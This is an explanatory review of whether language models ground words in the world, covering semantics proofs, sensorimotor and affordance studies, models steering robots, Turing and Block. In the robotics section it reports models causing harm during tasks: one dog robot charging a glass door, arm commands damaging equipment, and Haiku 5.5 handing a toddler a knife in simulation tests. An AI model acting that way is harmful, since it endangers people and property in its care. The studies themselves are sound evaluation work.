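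They imagined a system that can query whether any two expressions, e and e′, have the same value in any context, κ. If ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of e in κ, the answer is "yes" when ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ and "no" otherwise. The system succeeds if it can represent every expression so that another program can tell from the representations whether two expressions have the same value.

If every expression has the same value in all contexts, success is possible. To represent an expression, the system goes through all expressions in a fixed order and uses the first one with the same value. "2 + 2" and "3 + 1" therefore get the same representation as "4". In some languages, though, values depend on context. In code, for example, x may be 5 in one place and 7 in another. Merrill and colleagues also proved that, for some families of such languages, no program can succeed with every language in the family.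 A system has to answer after a finite number of questions, and two languages may give the same answers to all of those questions but differ elsewhere.

The second result concerns perfect success in the worst case, and a model can be right nearly all the time without meeting that standard. The result is therefore less worrying for language models than it may seem, even though English is full of words like "it" and "here", whose reference depends on context. The first result also offers them limited encouragement, because it assumes that the system can get a true answer about any pair of expressions, whereas real text is patchy and sometimes false. Even a system that succeeded would learn only that "north" and "the opposite of south" are equivalent, which still fits all eight ways of matching the words to the trees.

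### When the data show both ends

Bender and Koller argued that nobody can learn a link between two things from data that show only one of them. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, studied how a network learns such a link when its data show both. They used transcripts of conversations with small children, to which the transcribers had added notes about what was happening. The researchers gave each word two unrelated code numbers, one for the notes and one for speech, so the network started with no information connecting "book" in a note to "book" in speech.

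They trained networks from scratch to predict the next word, and then measured how much a relevant note helped. For a spoken word w, the measure is the average of

log [ P(w | a note that mentions w) / P(w | a note that mentions something else) ].

The measure is above zero if the spoken word "book" is more likely after a note about a book than after a note about a toy, for example. In two modern kinds of network, it rose steadily during training and kept rising even after simple counts of how often the two codes occurred together became worse at explaining it. An older kind of network, the LSTM, hardly learned the link.

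The researchers traced the link to a few attention heads in the network's middle layers. Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of the text to another. When they switched off these few heads, the network got worse at predicting the right word, and the word's surprisal (a measure of how unexpected it is) rose from 4.8 to 5.6. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads made almost no difference.

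As the researchers acknowledge, the notes are text too, so this experiment tests a connection between one set of symbols and another. They found similar heads when they used photographs instead of notes, which is better evidence of a link to things. The network learned this link without a body and without anyone programming it.

### Rating a flower

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared human ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 scales with those of four models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. Seven scales did not ask directly about the senses or movement, but about qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six asked how much people experience something through a particular sense, such as a flower through smell, and five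 asked how much they experience it through actions of a particular body part, such as the hands or torso.

For each model and each scale, the researchers checked whether the model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another.

| Scales | Comparisons | Model agreed about as well as another person |
|---|---:|---:|
| Not about the senses or movement | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
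| Movement | 20 | 2 |

All six successes on the senses and movement came from GPT-4. Xu and colleagues also took all the scales of one kind together and compared how close the words were to each other, for instance whether "pasta" was closer to "noodles" than to "roses". By this measure, the two OpenAI models did almost as well on the senses as on the non-sensory scales, but much worse on movement. The two Google models did about equally badly on the senses and movement.

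GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were largest on the scales closely related to vision, and Gemini's gains over PaLM showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The newer models differed from the older ones in other ways too, but it is hard to see why a general improvement would favour vision. Ratings for touch also improved, although neither newer model had a sense of touch. People's ratings for touch tend to correlate with their ratings for sight, so a model that learns about one can probably make better guesses about the other.

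The meaning of the ratings is less clear. When the researchers first asked the models how much they experienced each thing, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience it instead. The models were therefore rating people's experience, while the human participants had rated their own. A high score shows that a model knows about human experience, in the way blind people know about colour, not that it has the experience itself.

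A model may score low because writers leave out how much a flower involves the torso, or because it has the information but uses the scale differently from people. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, on human ratings and tested it on other English words. The correlation between its arrangement of the words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Even training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58. This training gave the model more human ratings but no sensory input. Training on questions and answers about the senses helped much less, so part of the gain may have come from learning how people use the scales. Either way, the original low score was not the limit of what a model can learn from human reports.

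The four models in the comparison are also old, since the researchers collected the OpenAI ratings in mid-2023. They got results comparable to GPT-4's from DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, but leading models have changed a lot since then.

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They gave Llama 3, a text-only model, descriptions of objects and asked it to name them. For example, it should answer "moon" when given a description of a glowing round thing in the night sky. The model was right 80 percent of the time after one example of the task and 89 percent after 24 examples.

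Then they examined the internal states that the descriptions produced in the model. People had looked at pictures of three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The model's states predicted their choices 52 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for an older method of representing words as numbers and 33 percent for guessing. The states also matched people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are, with a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.46 for the older method. Across 67 models, those that were better at finding the right word tended to arrange concepts more like the largest Llama 3 model.

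The two results are compatible. Text should be best at conveying relations between things, such as whether a spoon is more like a fork or a cloud. But writers often don't bother to mention how much people use their hands or noses in dealing with something.

### What comes to mind for "justice"

Abstract words should suit text-only learning, since nobody can point to what they name, such as justice. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested this by repeating two psychological experiments with 21 models. In one, they asked the models for four things that come to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and other inner states, social life, and mere associations between words.

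The models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned feelings less often. Across the nouns, the best model's pattern of answers correlated with people's at only about 0.38, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

But when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate how strongly words relate to emotion, colour, morality and so on, the best one scored 0.76, compared with about 0.87 for people. In two small models, they found internal features that corresponded to these ratings. Strengthening the feature for social life raised the share of social answers in the listing task by about 15 percentage points.

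So the models had much of the information but didn't produce it unprompted. That differs from what people do, but it is weak evidence that the text lacked something. Training after pretraining seems to be part of the cause, because versions without it resembled people somewhat more. Training on images didn't close the gap either.

### This plate and that plate

Writers rarely explain "this" and "that" because their readers already know how to use them. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) uses the two words as a test. Ava and Irie are at opposite ends of a long table with three plates of fruit on it. The reader plays Ava, who says, "Eat that plate of fruit." The reader must then decide whether the fruit left after that plate is emptied is near Ava, near Irie, in the middle, or in all these places.

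If Ava says "that plate", she most naturally means the one near Irie, so the fruit near Ava and in the middle should be left. If she says "this plate", she means the one near her, so the fruit near Irie and in the middle should be left. The researchers put questions like these to five models and 320 native speakers of English or Chinese. Some of the people saw versions with extra clues. The table gives percentages for the English questions in which Ava speaks and there are no extra clues.

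| | Expected answer to "this" | Expected answer to "that" | "All of the above" for "that" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English speakers | 76.5 | 81.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72 | 30 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 34 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 | 10 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 22 | 0 | 56 |
| Qwen3 Max | 20 | 0 | 84 |

English and Chinese speakers also differed. When Irie said "this plate", 86 percent of the Chinese answers took her point of view, compared with 62.5 percent of the English ones. But Chinese speakers were almost evenly divided over what Ava meant by "that". The researchers found no such difference between the models' answers in English and in Chinese.

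The results are bad, but Wang and colleagues go too far in concluding that models do not genuinely understand the contrast between "this" and "that". With "this", GPT-5.1 did almost as well as people. With "that", another 48 percent of Gemini's answers named only the fruit near Ava. Those answers omit the middle plate but get the contrast right. The required reply format also listed all four options, which may have encouraged some models to choose everything.

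The question described the table completely, so the models didn't fail because they couldn't see it. They needed to apply a convention that people follow without stating it. When the wording also included a possessive, as in "that plate of yours", Claude gave the expected answer 80 percent of the time instead of 34 percent.

### Which of these could hold water?

The psychologist James Gibson introduced the term "affordance" for what a thing allows someone to do with it. A chair affords sitting, for example. According to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), language models can learn affordances mostly because people write about them. Unusual uses are a harder test because hardly anyone has written about them.

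In 2000, Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson tried such a test on people and on a program that had learned from text. People could easily tell that a map would be better than a rock for fanning the coals of a barbecue, but the program could not. *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (2019) used more than 200,000 human judgements to test newer models, and concluded that they still learned only associations that people had explicitly written down. *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022) repeated the original test with several models. Only GPT-3 could distinguish sensible uses from silly ones, and its predictions accounted for just a third of the effect of this distinction on people's judgements.

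Glenberg and one of those researchers, Cameron Jones, described some of GPT-3's mistakes in an article for The Conversation. GPT-3 chose a stone over a paper map for fanning coals, and a hamburger bun over a sandwich wrapper for covering one's hair at work. GPT-4 got these questions right, so they looked for stranger ones. When they asked whether a cup or a light bulb, each with the bottom cut off, would be better for holding water, GPT-4 chose the cup. A cup without a bottom can't hold water, but the bulb can if it is turned over. Glenberg and Jones argued that a model without a body can only fake knowledge of affordances, by drawing on something similar in its training text.

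Newer models have made that harder to believe. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, wrote 20 new problems in which the usual tool is missing and the best substitute is an unlikely object. In one, the task is to carry water without a glass, and the options are a plate, a fork, a swimming cap and something irrelevant. GPT-3.5 chose the swimming cap only 10 percent of the time, and sometimes rejected it on the grounds that such caps keep water out. GPT-4o chose it every time, and explained that a waterproof cap will hold water if turned upside down. Over all 20 problems in the second experiment, people scored 88 percent, and GPT-4o scored 86 percent when asked to assess each object before choosing.

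GPT-4o had learned from images as well as text, so its success doesn't show what text alone can do. But seeing the objects didn't help much. GPT-4o did about equally well with pictures and words, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 75 to 47 percent when pictures replaced words.

Models did less well in tests from 2026. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the player eight possible uses for a hidden object. The player has to work out which one fits by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface. The best of 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 45.9 percent of games and GPT-5 in 35.5 percent, while people succeeded in 64.2 percent. When told what the object was and asked for its use, the models scored between 54.6 and 75.6 percent.

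Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that models often recall what familiar objects are for instead of reasoning from their physical properties. That is probably part of the explanation, but winning the game also depends on skilful questioning. A program that always asked the question that narrowed the options most won only 51.2 percent of the time. The models gained very little new information after about their fifth question, so they may have known more about the objects than they managed to use.

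*BrainBench* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The best of eight leading models correctly answered 80.3 percent of its questions, which people find trivially easy. The paper attributes the errors to shortcuts that usually work, not to a lack of knowledge about the world. Stronger models have appeared since both tests, so the scores reflect early 2026 at best.

One failure does look like a lack of knowledge. Gjerde and colleagues asked how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a kitchen knife. The answer was a ruler, which 80 percent of people chose. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o nearly always rejected it as not sharp enough and tended to pick the vegetable peeler. A ruler is too blunt to cut most things, but it is thin and hard enough to cut a cucumber. The researchers suggest that this may be difficult to learn without handling such objects. Perhaps it is, but a reader can now learn it from their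 paper without having handled either one.

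## What happens when a language model is given a camera and a robot body?

A model that can explain which tool would cut a cucumber might still be unable to find that tool on a crowded worktop. Researchers can test this fairly directly by sending the model pictures from a robot's camera and letting its replies control the motors, so that it has to identify objects and handle them. Since 2025, several groups have tried this with general-purpose models not trained for the robot being used.

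### Finding a toy penguin

Spinelli and Martins (2026), in *Embodied GPT-5.1*, put OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in charge of a small two-wheeled robot at the University of São Paulo. The model had to find a plush penguin and touch it. The robot had a camera at the front but no sense of touch. Control went round in a loop:

1. The robot takes a still picture and sends it to the model, along with the earlier pictures and the model's earlier notes.
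2. The model writes a few sentences about what is in view and what to do next.
3. It gives one command: drive forwards for some number of seconds, reverse for some number of seconds, or turn by some number of degrees.
4. The robot carries out the command, stops and takes the next picture.

The loop ended when the model declared the mission accomplished.

In one run the toy penguin was slightly left of centre in the picture, and the model drove the robot 60 centimetres towards it. That was too far, and the penguin dropped out of view. The model wrote that the penguin must now be off to the left and turned the robot 25 degrees that way, which brought the penguin back into view. Because the latest picture didn't show the penguin, the model had to work out its direction from an earlier picture and the robot's movement since then.

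Later in the same run, the model lost the penguin again and turned only 8 degrees, which wasn't enough. It then drove to a second penguin across the room, near a red cabinet, although it had just written that the first was to its left. Spinelli and Martins could not tell whether it had confused the two or given up on the first. Either way, it could recognise a penguin but did not keep track of a particular one. Someone fixing a tap needs both abilities, since there may be several valves under the sink.

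GPT-5.1 also steered clumsily. It often set off with the penguin to one side, corrected by a few degrees and set off again, so the robot approached in a spiral. A person would turn the robot to face the penguin and then drive straight at it.

When the robot started facing a wall, so that the model had to search first, it touched the penguin in four of five trials. In the fifth, it got stuck against a table leg that it couldn't feel. The second mission was to knock the penguin over with the camera. The model succeeded in two of five trials, found the penguin but couldn't topple it in one, and never found it in the other two. During one success, the robot ended up pressed against the toy, where the camera showed almost nothing useful. The model reversed 14 centimetres to look, saw that the penguin was still upright, rammed it again and reversed again to check.

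The trials show that a general-purpose model can sometimes find a named object in an ordinary room and act on it. Spinelli and Martins see signs of spatial and physical understanding in the results, and a challenge to the view that such understanding needs a body. But ten trials with one model and one toy are weak evidence for these claims. Four successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate between about 28 and 99 percent. Spinelli and Martins also didn't compare GPT-5.1 with a simple program that turns until it detects the toy and then drives forwards.

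### Pointing at things in pictures

Some much larger tests measure only pointing. In Point-Bench, a model receives a photograph and an instruction and has to mark the right spot. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the benchmark's five kinds of task: identifying a suitable tool, such as "the object you would use to open the bottle", judging where things are in relation to each other, reasoning about the scene, following directions from a reference point, and counting things by pointing to each one.

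*MolmoPoint* (2026) gives average scores of 89.1 percent for people, 67.1 percent for Gemini-Robotics-ER-1.5, which Google built for robots, and 62.8 percent for the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people on tasks about position, scoring 70.3 percent compared with 83.6 percent for people. It did worst at following directions from a reference point, scoring 41 percent compared with 86.3 percent.

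Both Gemini models date from 2025. *GroundingPI* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on 34 benchmarks that involve locating things in images. Astra averaged 71.5 percent and still had trouble with crowded scenes and tiny objects. A far smaller model that Yu and colleagues trained specifically for locating things averaged 73.7 percent. Pointing well therefore doesn't require the broad knowledge that makes Astra a good adviser, which fits the earlier example of the phone app.

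### Fetching a beach ball

In August 2025 Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams. Each team had one day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

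Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the dog's camera and its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The team without Claude believed false information they found online, rejected the easiest way of connecting, and made progress only after the organisers gave them a hint. But they were faster at writing a program to steer the dog and at working out how to track its position. Neither team could program the dog to bring back the ball by itself.

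In that experiment, people did most of the work with the robot dog, and Claude advised them and wrote programs. Anthropic had checked beforehand whether the model, Claude Opus 4.1, could do the tasks alone, and it could not even connect to the dog. Less than a year later, in *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working by itself. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction, and approved the model's commands and its moves from one task to the next. The five tasks in the table are connecting to the camera, connecting to the lidar, writing a steering program, tracking the dog's position and detecting the ball. The times for Opus 4.7 come from three trials.

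| | Four tasks that both teams completed | All five tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Not completed |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

The comparison involves only eight people, who were new to the robot, and Anthropic was testing its own product. But these weaknesses could hardly explain such a large difference.

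Opus 4.7 failed at the same point as the people had. It lined the dog up behind the ball but couldn't control it well enough to knock the ball back to the start. The volunteers had managed this in 2025 when they steered by hand. After some practice, they could see the ball going off course and adjust the next nudge. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do this with more time and better supporting software.

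Project Fetch is weaker evidence about referential competence than the times suggest. Opus 4.7 wrote a program that found the ball with an existing object-detection method, rather than looking for it as GPT-5.1 looked for the penguin. A blind programmer could write such a program without being able to recognise a beach ball by sight.

### The right tile in the wrong grip

Robot arms test handling more strictly. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave several models control of arms and legged robots, and found that the results depended heavily on how the model was connected to the machine. When the models chose each movement of a simulated arm, in tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, the best one succeeded 5.5 percent of the time and several never did. Models did better with a simulated robot dog when they gave commands such as "forward" and "turn" and separate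 software controlled the legs.

Speed was part of the problem. Keeping a legged robot upright in real time would take about 83 corrections a second, whereas the models produced one every two and a half to five seconds. But direct control still mostly failed when Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while each model chose its next command. The models also had trouble locating things exactly. In one set of arm tasks, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6 to 32 percent when the researchers let it move a small cross over the picture and read off which object was under it and how far away that object was.

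One model controlling a real robot dog recognised a bin in its path but wrongly concluded that the dog would pass to one side of it. The dog caught a leg in the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, saw the table it was looking for reflected in a glass door and made the dog charge at the door until someone stopped it. No model could steer the dog through a full lap of the office corridors. Some missed a turning, and others went wrong because they thought they had already turned a corner.

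*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 42 simulated tasks with two robot arms, with 50 attempts at each task. Its average success rate was only 22.5 percent, but that put it ahead of all 40 specialised robot models on the benchmark's public list. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, managed 0.9 percent with the same cameras and controls, so the equipment alone isn't enough for a language model to do these tasks well. The table shows some of the tasks on which Astra and the specialised models differed most.

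| Task | GPT-6 Astra (%) | Best specialised model (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arrange digits to make the largest number | 60 | 4.7 |
| Stack blocks according to a verbal instruction | 40 | 2.7 |
| Sort objects according to a verbal instruction | 30 | 0.7 |
| Play a matching mahjong tile | 0 | 90 |
| Build a tower | 2 | 78.7 |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0 | 59.3 |

The comparison slightly favours Astra, which also received a written description of each task, but the pattern is still clear. Astra did well when the hard part was working out what to do with which object, and badly when the hard part was the movement. Zhang and colleagues show it selecting the correct tile in the mahjong task, which it never completed. In the tower task, it knocked over the blocks it had already stacked while reaching for the next one.

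*VICTR*, a study of robot learning, describes the same division. In its pilot test (2026), Astra always identified the relevant objects and what each was for, but physical execution limited its performance. But in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), Astra went for the wrong bowl, choosing one on top of a cabinet when the instruction was about the one in the drawer.

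They also found that Astra's success depends on how much precision a task demands. With demonstrations to learn from, it succeeded 83.5 percent of the time on a varied version of the benchmark that Berman and colleagues had adapted for their arm tasks. Without demonstrations, it succeeded 11.1 percent of the time on new tasks that required exact alignment and combined turning with sliding. With real arms, again without demonstrations, it succeeded 40 percent of the time, mostly at picking things up and putting them down. Zhang and colleagues stopped their own tests on real arms because some of Astra's commands damaged the equipment.

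Astra can use feedback, though. Zhang and colleagues took eight situations in which it could pick up an object and reversed the directions of its commands without explaining the change. It still succeeded in four. In one of them, it noted that it had mixed up forwards and backwards. Seeing where the arm goes after a command can help settle which way is "forwards", as the sunrise did with the compass words.

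Correcting one movement at a time works for scissors on a table because they stay still. It works badly for a rolling ball, and Astra also missed an object on a moving conveyor belt. So a model with a camera and some way to act shows a good deal of referential competence, including naming and application, but it is worse at precise control through continuous feedback.

A model can also know the relevant facts about an object and still fail to apply them to what is in front of it. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models on everyday situations, first as written questions and then as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always responded well in writing, but as robot controllers they often misunderstood their surroundings. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.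 The situations were designed to provoke failures, so we can infer little from this rate about ordinary use. The contrast between the models' written answers and their actions recalls H.J.A., the stroke patient who knew about carrots but couldn't recognise a drawing of one.

### Plugging in the camera

Connecting GPT-5.1 to the robot in São Paulo didn't change the model's parameters, which creates a problem for the pointing requirement. If understanding "penguin" requires the ability to find one, then either the model began to understand the word when someone connected the robot and stopped when they switched it off, which is hard to believe, or it had the ability all along and lacked only the equipment. Defenders of the requirement can accept the second option, but they then have to count a multimodal adviser as meeting the requirement even while it has no camera. Searle would say that the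 camera only gave the model more symbols, but that objection applies to the requirement as much as to the model.

The same reasoning doesn't extend easily to the text-only adviser, because GPT-5.1 and the other models that steered these robots from pictures had learned from images as well as text. Captioned photographs supply the evidence that Bender and Koller's octopus lacked. The penguin trials therefore can't show that anyone could learn to find a penguin from text alone. They do suggest that a learner can learn to find one from pictures and text without ever having handled a penguin. Even that is tentative, because OpenAI has not published a full account of GPT-5.1's training data, and outsiders can't rule out that it included material from robots.

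In 2022 Jack Merullo and colleagues connected a text-only language model to a separate network that processes images. They left both unchanged and trained only a simple linear conversion between them, using pictures with captions. The language model could then describe new pictures. A simple conversion was evidently enough to link pictures to what the model had learned from text, but learning that conversion still required examples.

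Touch is another useful comparison, because a general-purpose model has probably had little or no training with touch sensors. Zhou and colleagues gave Astra five simulated tasks that depend on contact, such as plugging in a cable, with 100 attempts under each condition. It succeeded 14 percent of the time with ordinary cameras alone, 30 percent with raw images from touch sensors added, and 50 percent with the measured forces added as text instead. In one example, the force rose sharply, and Astra backed off, corrected the position and tried again. It seems to have applied general knowledge about pushing and resistance to a new sense, and to have done so best when the readings came as words and numbers. This is some reason to expect that a text-only model's knowledge would also be usable once something connected it to physical objects.

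Berman and colleagues also stopped giving pictures to the model controlling the arm. Instead, another model viewed the scene and described it in words. The older Claude models made more progress with the descriptions than with the pictures, while the newer ones did slightly worse. A model can therefore steer an arm from a description. But these models had also been trained on images, and the descriptions still depended on another model viewing the scene.

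### Can software take the place of a body?

If the missing link is all that matters, it need not come from a robot. The case that Ma and Narayanan make for grounding without a body runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is intelligent if it has goals that motivate it, can predict what will happen, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience.
2. Everything on this list except prediction requires grounding. The agent has to connect its symbols to an environment that responds consistently, and to treat some outcomes there as better than others.
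3. A software environment can provide this.
4. Therefore an agent can be intelligent without a body.

The internet agent they imagine works with a cooperative human and has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares how much each earns, and does more of whichever pays best.

Step 3 is convincing for things that exist in software, and models are already good at finding them. *GroundAnything* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 93.2 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items in complex software. *PointerBench* (2026) requires finer aim, and Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 83.2 percent. It scored 97.6 percent on the spreadsheet tasks but only 69.6 percent on the text tasks. Two other models scored only about 3 percent, mainly because they gave positions in a different coordinate system from the one the test required, so their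 low scores are weak evidence of whether they had found the right items.

Software also suits an agent that corrects its mistakes slowly, because a button stays where it is, the program usually waits, and error messages often show what went wrong. A software agent meets even the strict pointing requirement for "file" and "button", since it can pick out the files and buttons it is talking about and act on them.

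An agent that deals only with files and programs couldn't work out "valve" from "water" and "stop", as the reader of the toy dictionary did. It could learn "stop" by halting a program, but nothing it does there would teach it "water".

Ma and Narayanan answer a similar objection by arguing that the limits of digital environments are practical, not matters of principle. Pictures and sounds can carry much information about the physical world, and AI systems have learned something about gravity from images alone. They concede that having a body may be the only workable way to acquire physical intuition, but deny that intelligence requires it. This reply may be enough to defend their conclusion about intelligence, but it doesn't show that their agent would understand "Turn the valve clockwise", because the agent could earn a good living online without knowing what a valve is.

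Practice with a simulated valve would help the agent predict how real valves behave. The simulated valve would still be a set of numbers in a program, and Putnam's brain-in-a-vat thought experiment suggests that the agent's word "valve" might refer to those numbers. But whoever wrote the simulation presumably modelled it on real valves, which would link the word to them through other people, just as text does.

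Software can also act on physical things directly. Suppose the owner of the dripping tap has an internet-connected motorised valve and water meter. An agent sends the command to close the valve, reads that the flow has dropped to zero, then opens the valve and detects the flow returning. It has interacted with a particular valve without an arm or a camera, much as physicists interact with electrons through instruments. A defender of embodiment could call the motor and the meter a kind of body, but that would make a body any equipment that lets a system affect a thing and detect the result. The disagreement with Ma and Narayanan would then be mostly about the word "body".

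## How does understanding differ from behaving as if one understands?

Two systems might give the owner of the dripping tap the same correct advice and answer any further question identically. Could one of them understand the advice while the other only behaved as if it did? In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, Trott calls people who judge understanding by behaviour the "duck camp", presumably after the saying that whatever quacks like a duck is probably a duck. The opposing view, which Trott calls "axiomatic rejection", is that understanding also requires particular properties or mechanisms beneath the behaviour. Candidates include contact with things, the right kind of processing, and conscious experience.

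### Judging by behaviour

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing considered the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss, so he proposed a game to replace it. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute versions of this game with GPT-4.5, which they had told to play a particular human character. Interrogators picked it as the human 73 percent of the time.

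Turing expected people to object that a machine might produce the right words without meaning anything by them. He replied with an imaginary oral exam about Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate says it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the candidate answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that anyone would dismiss a machine that could keep this up. He added that people also have only behaviour to go on when they judge one another.

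Turing treated good conversation as evidence of thinking, not as a definition of it. He allowed that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would fail his test. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett went further. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes three ways to predict what something will do. We can reason from physics, from what its designer built it to do, or from what would be sensible given the beliefs and aims we attribute to it. Dennett calls the third method the intentional stance. Hardly anyone could predict a chess program's next move from the currents in its chips, but a strong player can often do it by asking which move would help the program win. Dennett holds that if the intentional stance predicts something's behaviour reliably and in rich detail, then that thing really has beliefs, and no further fact could show that it was only pretending.

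The stance works quite well on the tap adviser. Suppose the owner reports that the valve is stuck. If we assume that the adviser aims to stop the leak and believes the water must be off before the tap comes apart, we will expect it to suggest shutting off the main supply, and we will usually be right. The method fails when the adviser invents a second valve behind the boiler. Dennett thinks understanding comes in degrees, so for him failures like that would make the adviser's belief patchier.

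An AI adviser may still fall short if we judge understanding by behaviour, because behaviour includes more than conversation. When someone says "Pass me the valve", a text-only system can't hand it over, so it does not behave as if it understood. The pointing requirement is also about what a system can do, so its defenders can apply it without examining the system's internal workings.

### A machine that looks everything up

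In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses without working anything out. Its programmers have listed in advance every sensible conversation up to a certain length, and the machine finds the conversation so far in the list and prints the next line. It could advise the tap's owner as well as any plumber, yet Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking.

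To estimate how long the list would be, suppose that each of the owner's messages has 20 words, with only 10 sensible choices for each word. That makes 10²⁰ possible first messages. The machine needs a separate entry for each possible conversation so far, because the right reply to "It's still dripping" depends on what the owner has already tried. It therefore needs 10⁴⁰ entries for the second reply and 10⁸⁰ for the fourth, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. A conversation with ten messages from the owner needs about 10²⁰⁰.

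Nobody could build such a machine, but it still makes trouble for one definition of understanding:

1. If understanding were nothing more than the ability to give sensible answers, anything with that ability would understand.
2. Block's machine would have that ability.
3. Block's machine would not understand anything.
4. Therefore understanding is something more than that ability.

A definition has to fit imaginary cases as well as real ones, so pointing out that the machine is impossible in practice doesn't answer the argument. Someone could deny premise 3, but few people would want to say that a list understands plumbing. The duck camp can more easily give up the definition and keep the claim that behaviour is good evidence of understanding. Block's machine doesn't threaten that claim, because if faking a long conversation by lookup needs more entries than there are atoms, then anything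 that manages a long conversation is doing something other than lookup.

That includes language models such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion parameters, or one for every 800 million of the possible first messages in the count above. It can't have stored a reply to each message, so it must use what different messages have in common, which might be shallow. A model could learn that "valve" and "close" usually go with "clockwise" and apply this even to the rare valve that closes counterclockwise.

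The argument also applies to pointing. Suppose Block's machine had a camera and an arm, and its list paired every possible sequence of pictures and instructions with a movement. It would find the valve, name it and turn it, but it would still be looking up each movement in a list. Anyone who accepts that the talking version understands nothing should say the same of this one. Being able to pick out and handle things therefore can't be all there is to understanding, though it may still be part of it.

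### Looking for understanding inside

If the process matters, researchers can try to find out what it is. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea, which they find in Wittgenstein and many later philosophers, that to understand something is to see how its parts are connected. They then ask whether language models contain mechanisms that make such connections, and distinguish three levels:

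- Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects things through facts, and keeps track as the facts change.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that produces them all.

Their main example of the lowest level comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model in which researchers at Anthropic found an internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern became active when the input mentioned the bridge, in many languages, or showed it in a photograph, and it became strongly active for nothing else. The researchers then fixed the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model normally answered that it had none, but now it replied that it was the bridge, so the pattern affected what the model wrote. For the middle level, Beckmann and Queloz use the network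 that kept track of an Othello board.

The example of principled understanding is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers that wrap round, as the hours do on a clock. The numbers wrapped round at 113, so 55 + 71 gave 126 − 113 = 13. The network was given some of the 12,769 possible sums and no explanation of addition. It soon got all of those sums right but did badly on ones it had not seen. At that stage it was, in effect, a very small version of Block's machine. After about 10,000 passes through the same sums, its accuracy on new ones rose to nearly 100 percent.

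Nanda and colleagues worked out what had changed. The network had come to treat each number as an angle on a circle, and added two numbers by adding their angles. It did this on several circles at once. The score it gave to a possible answer c for the sum a + b was roughly

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

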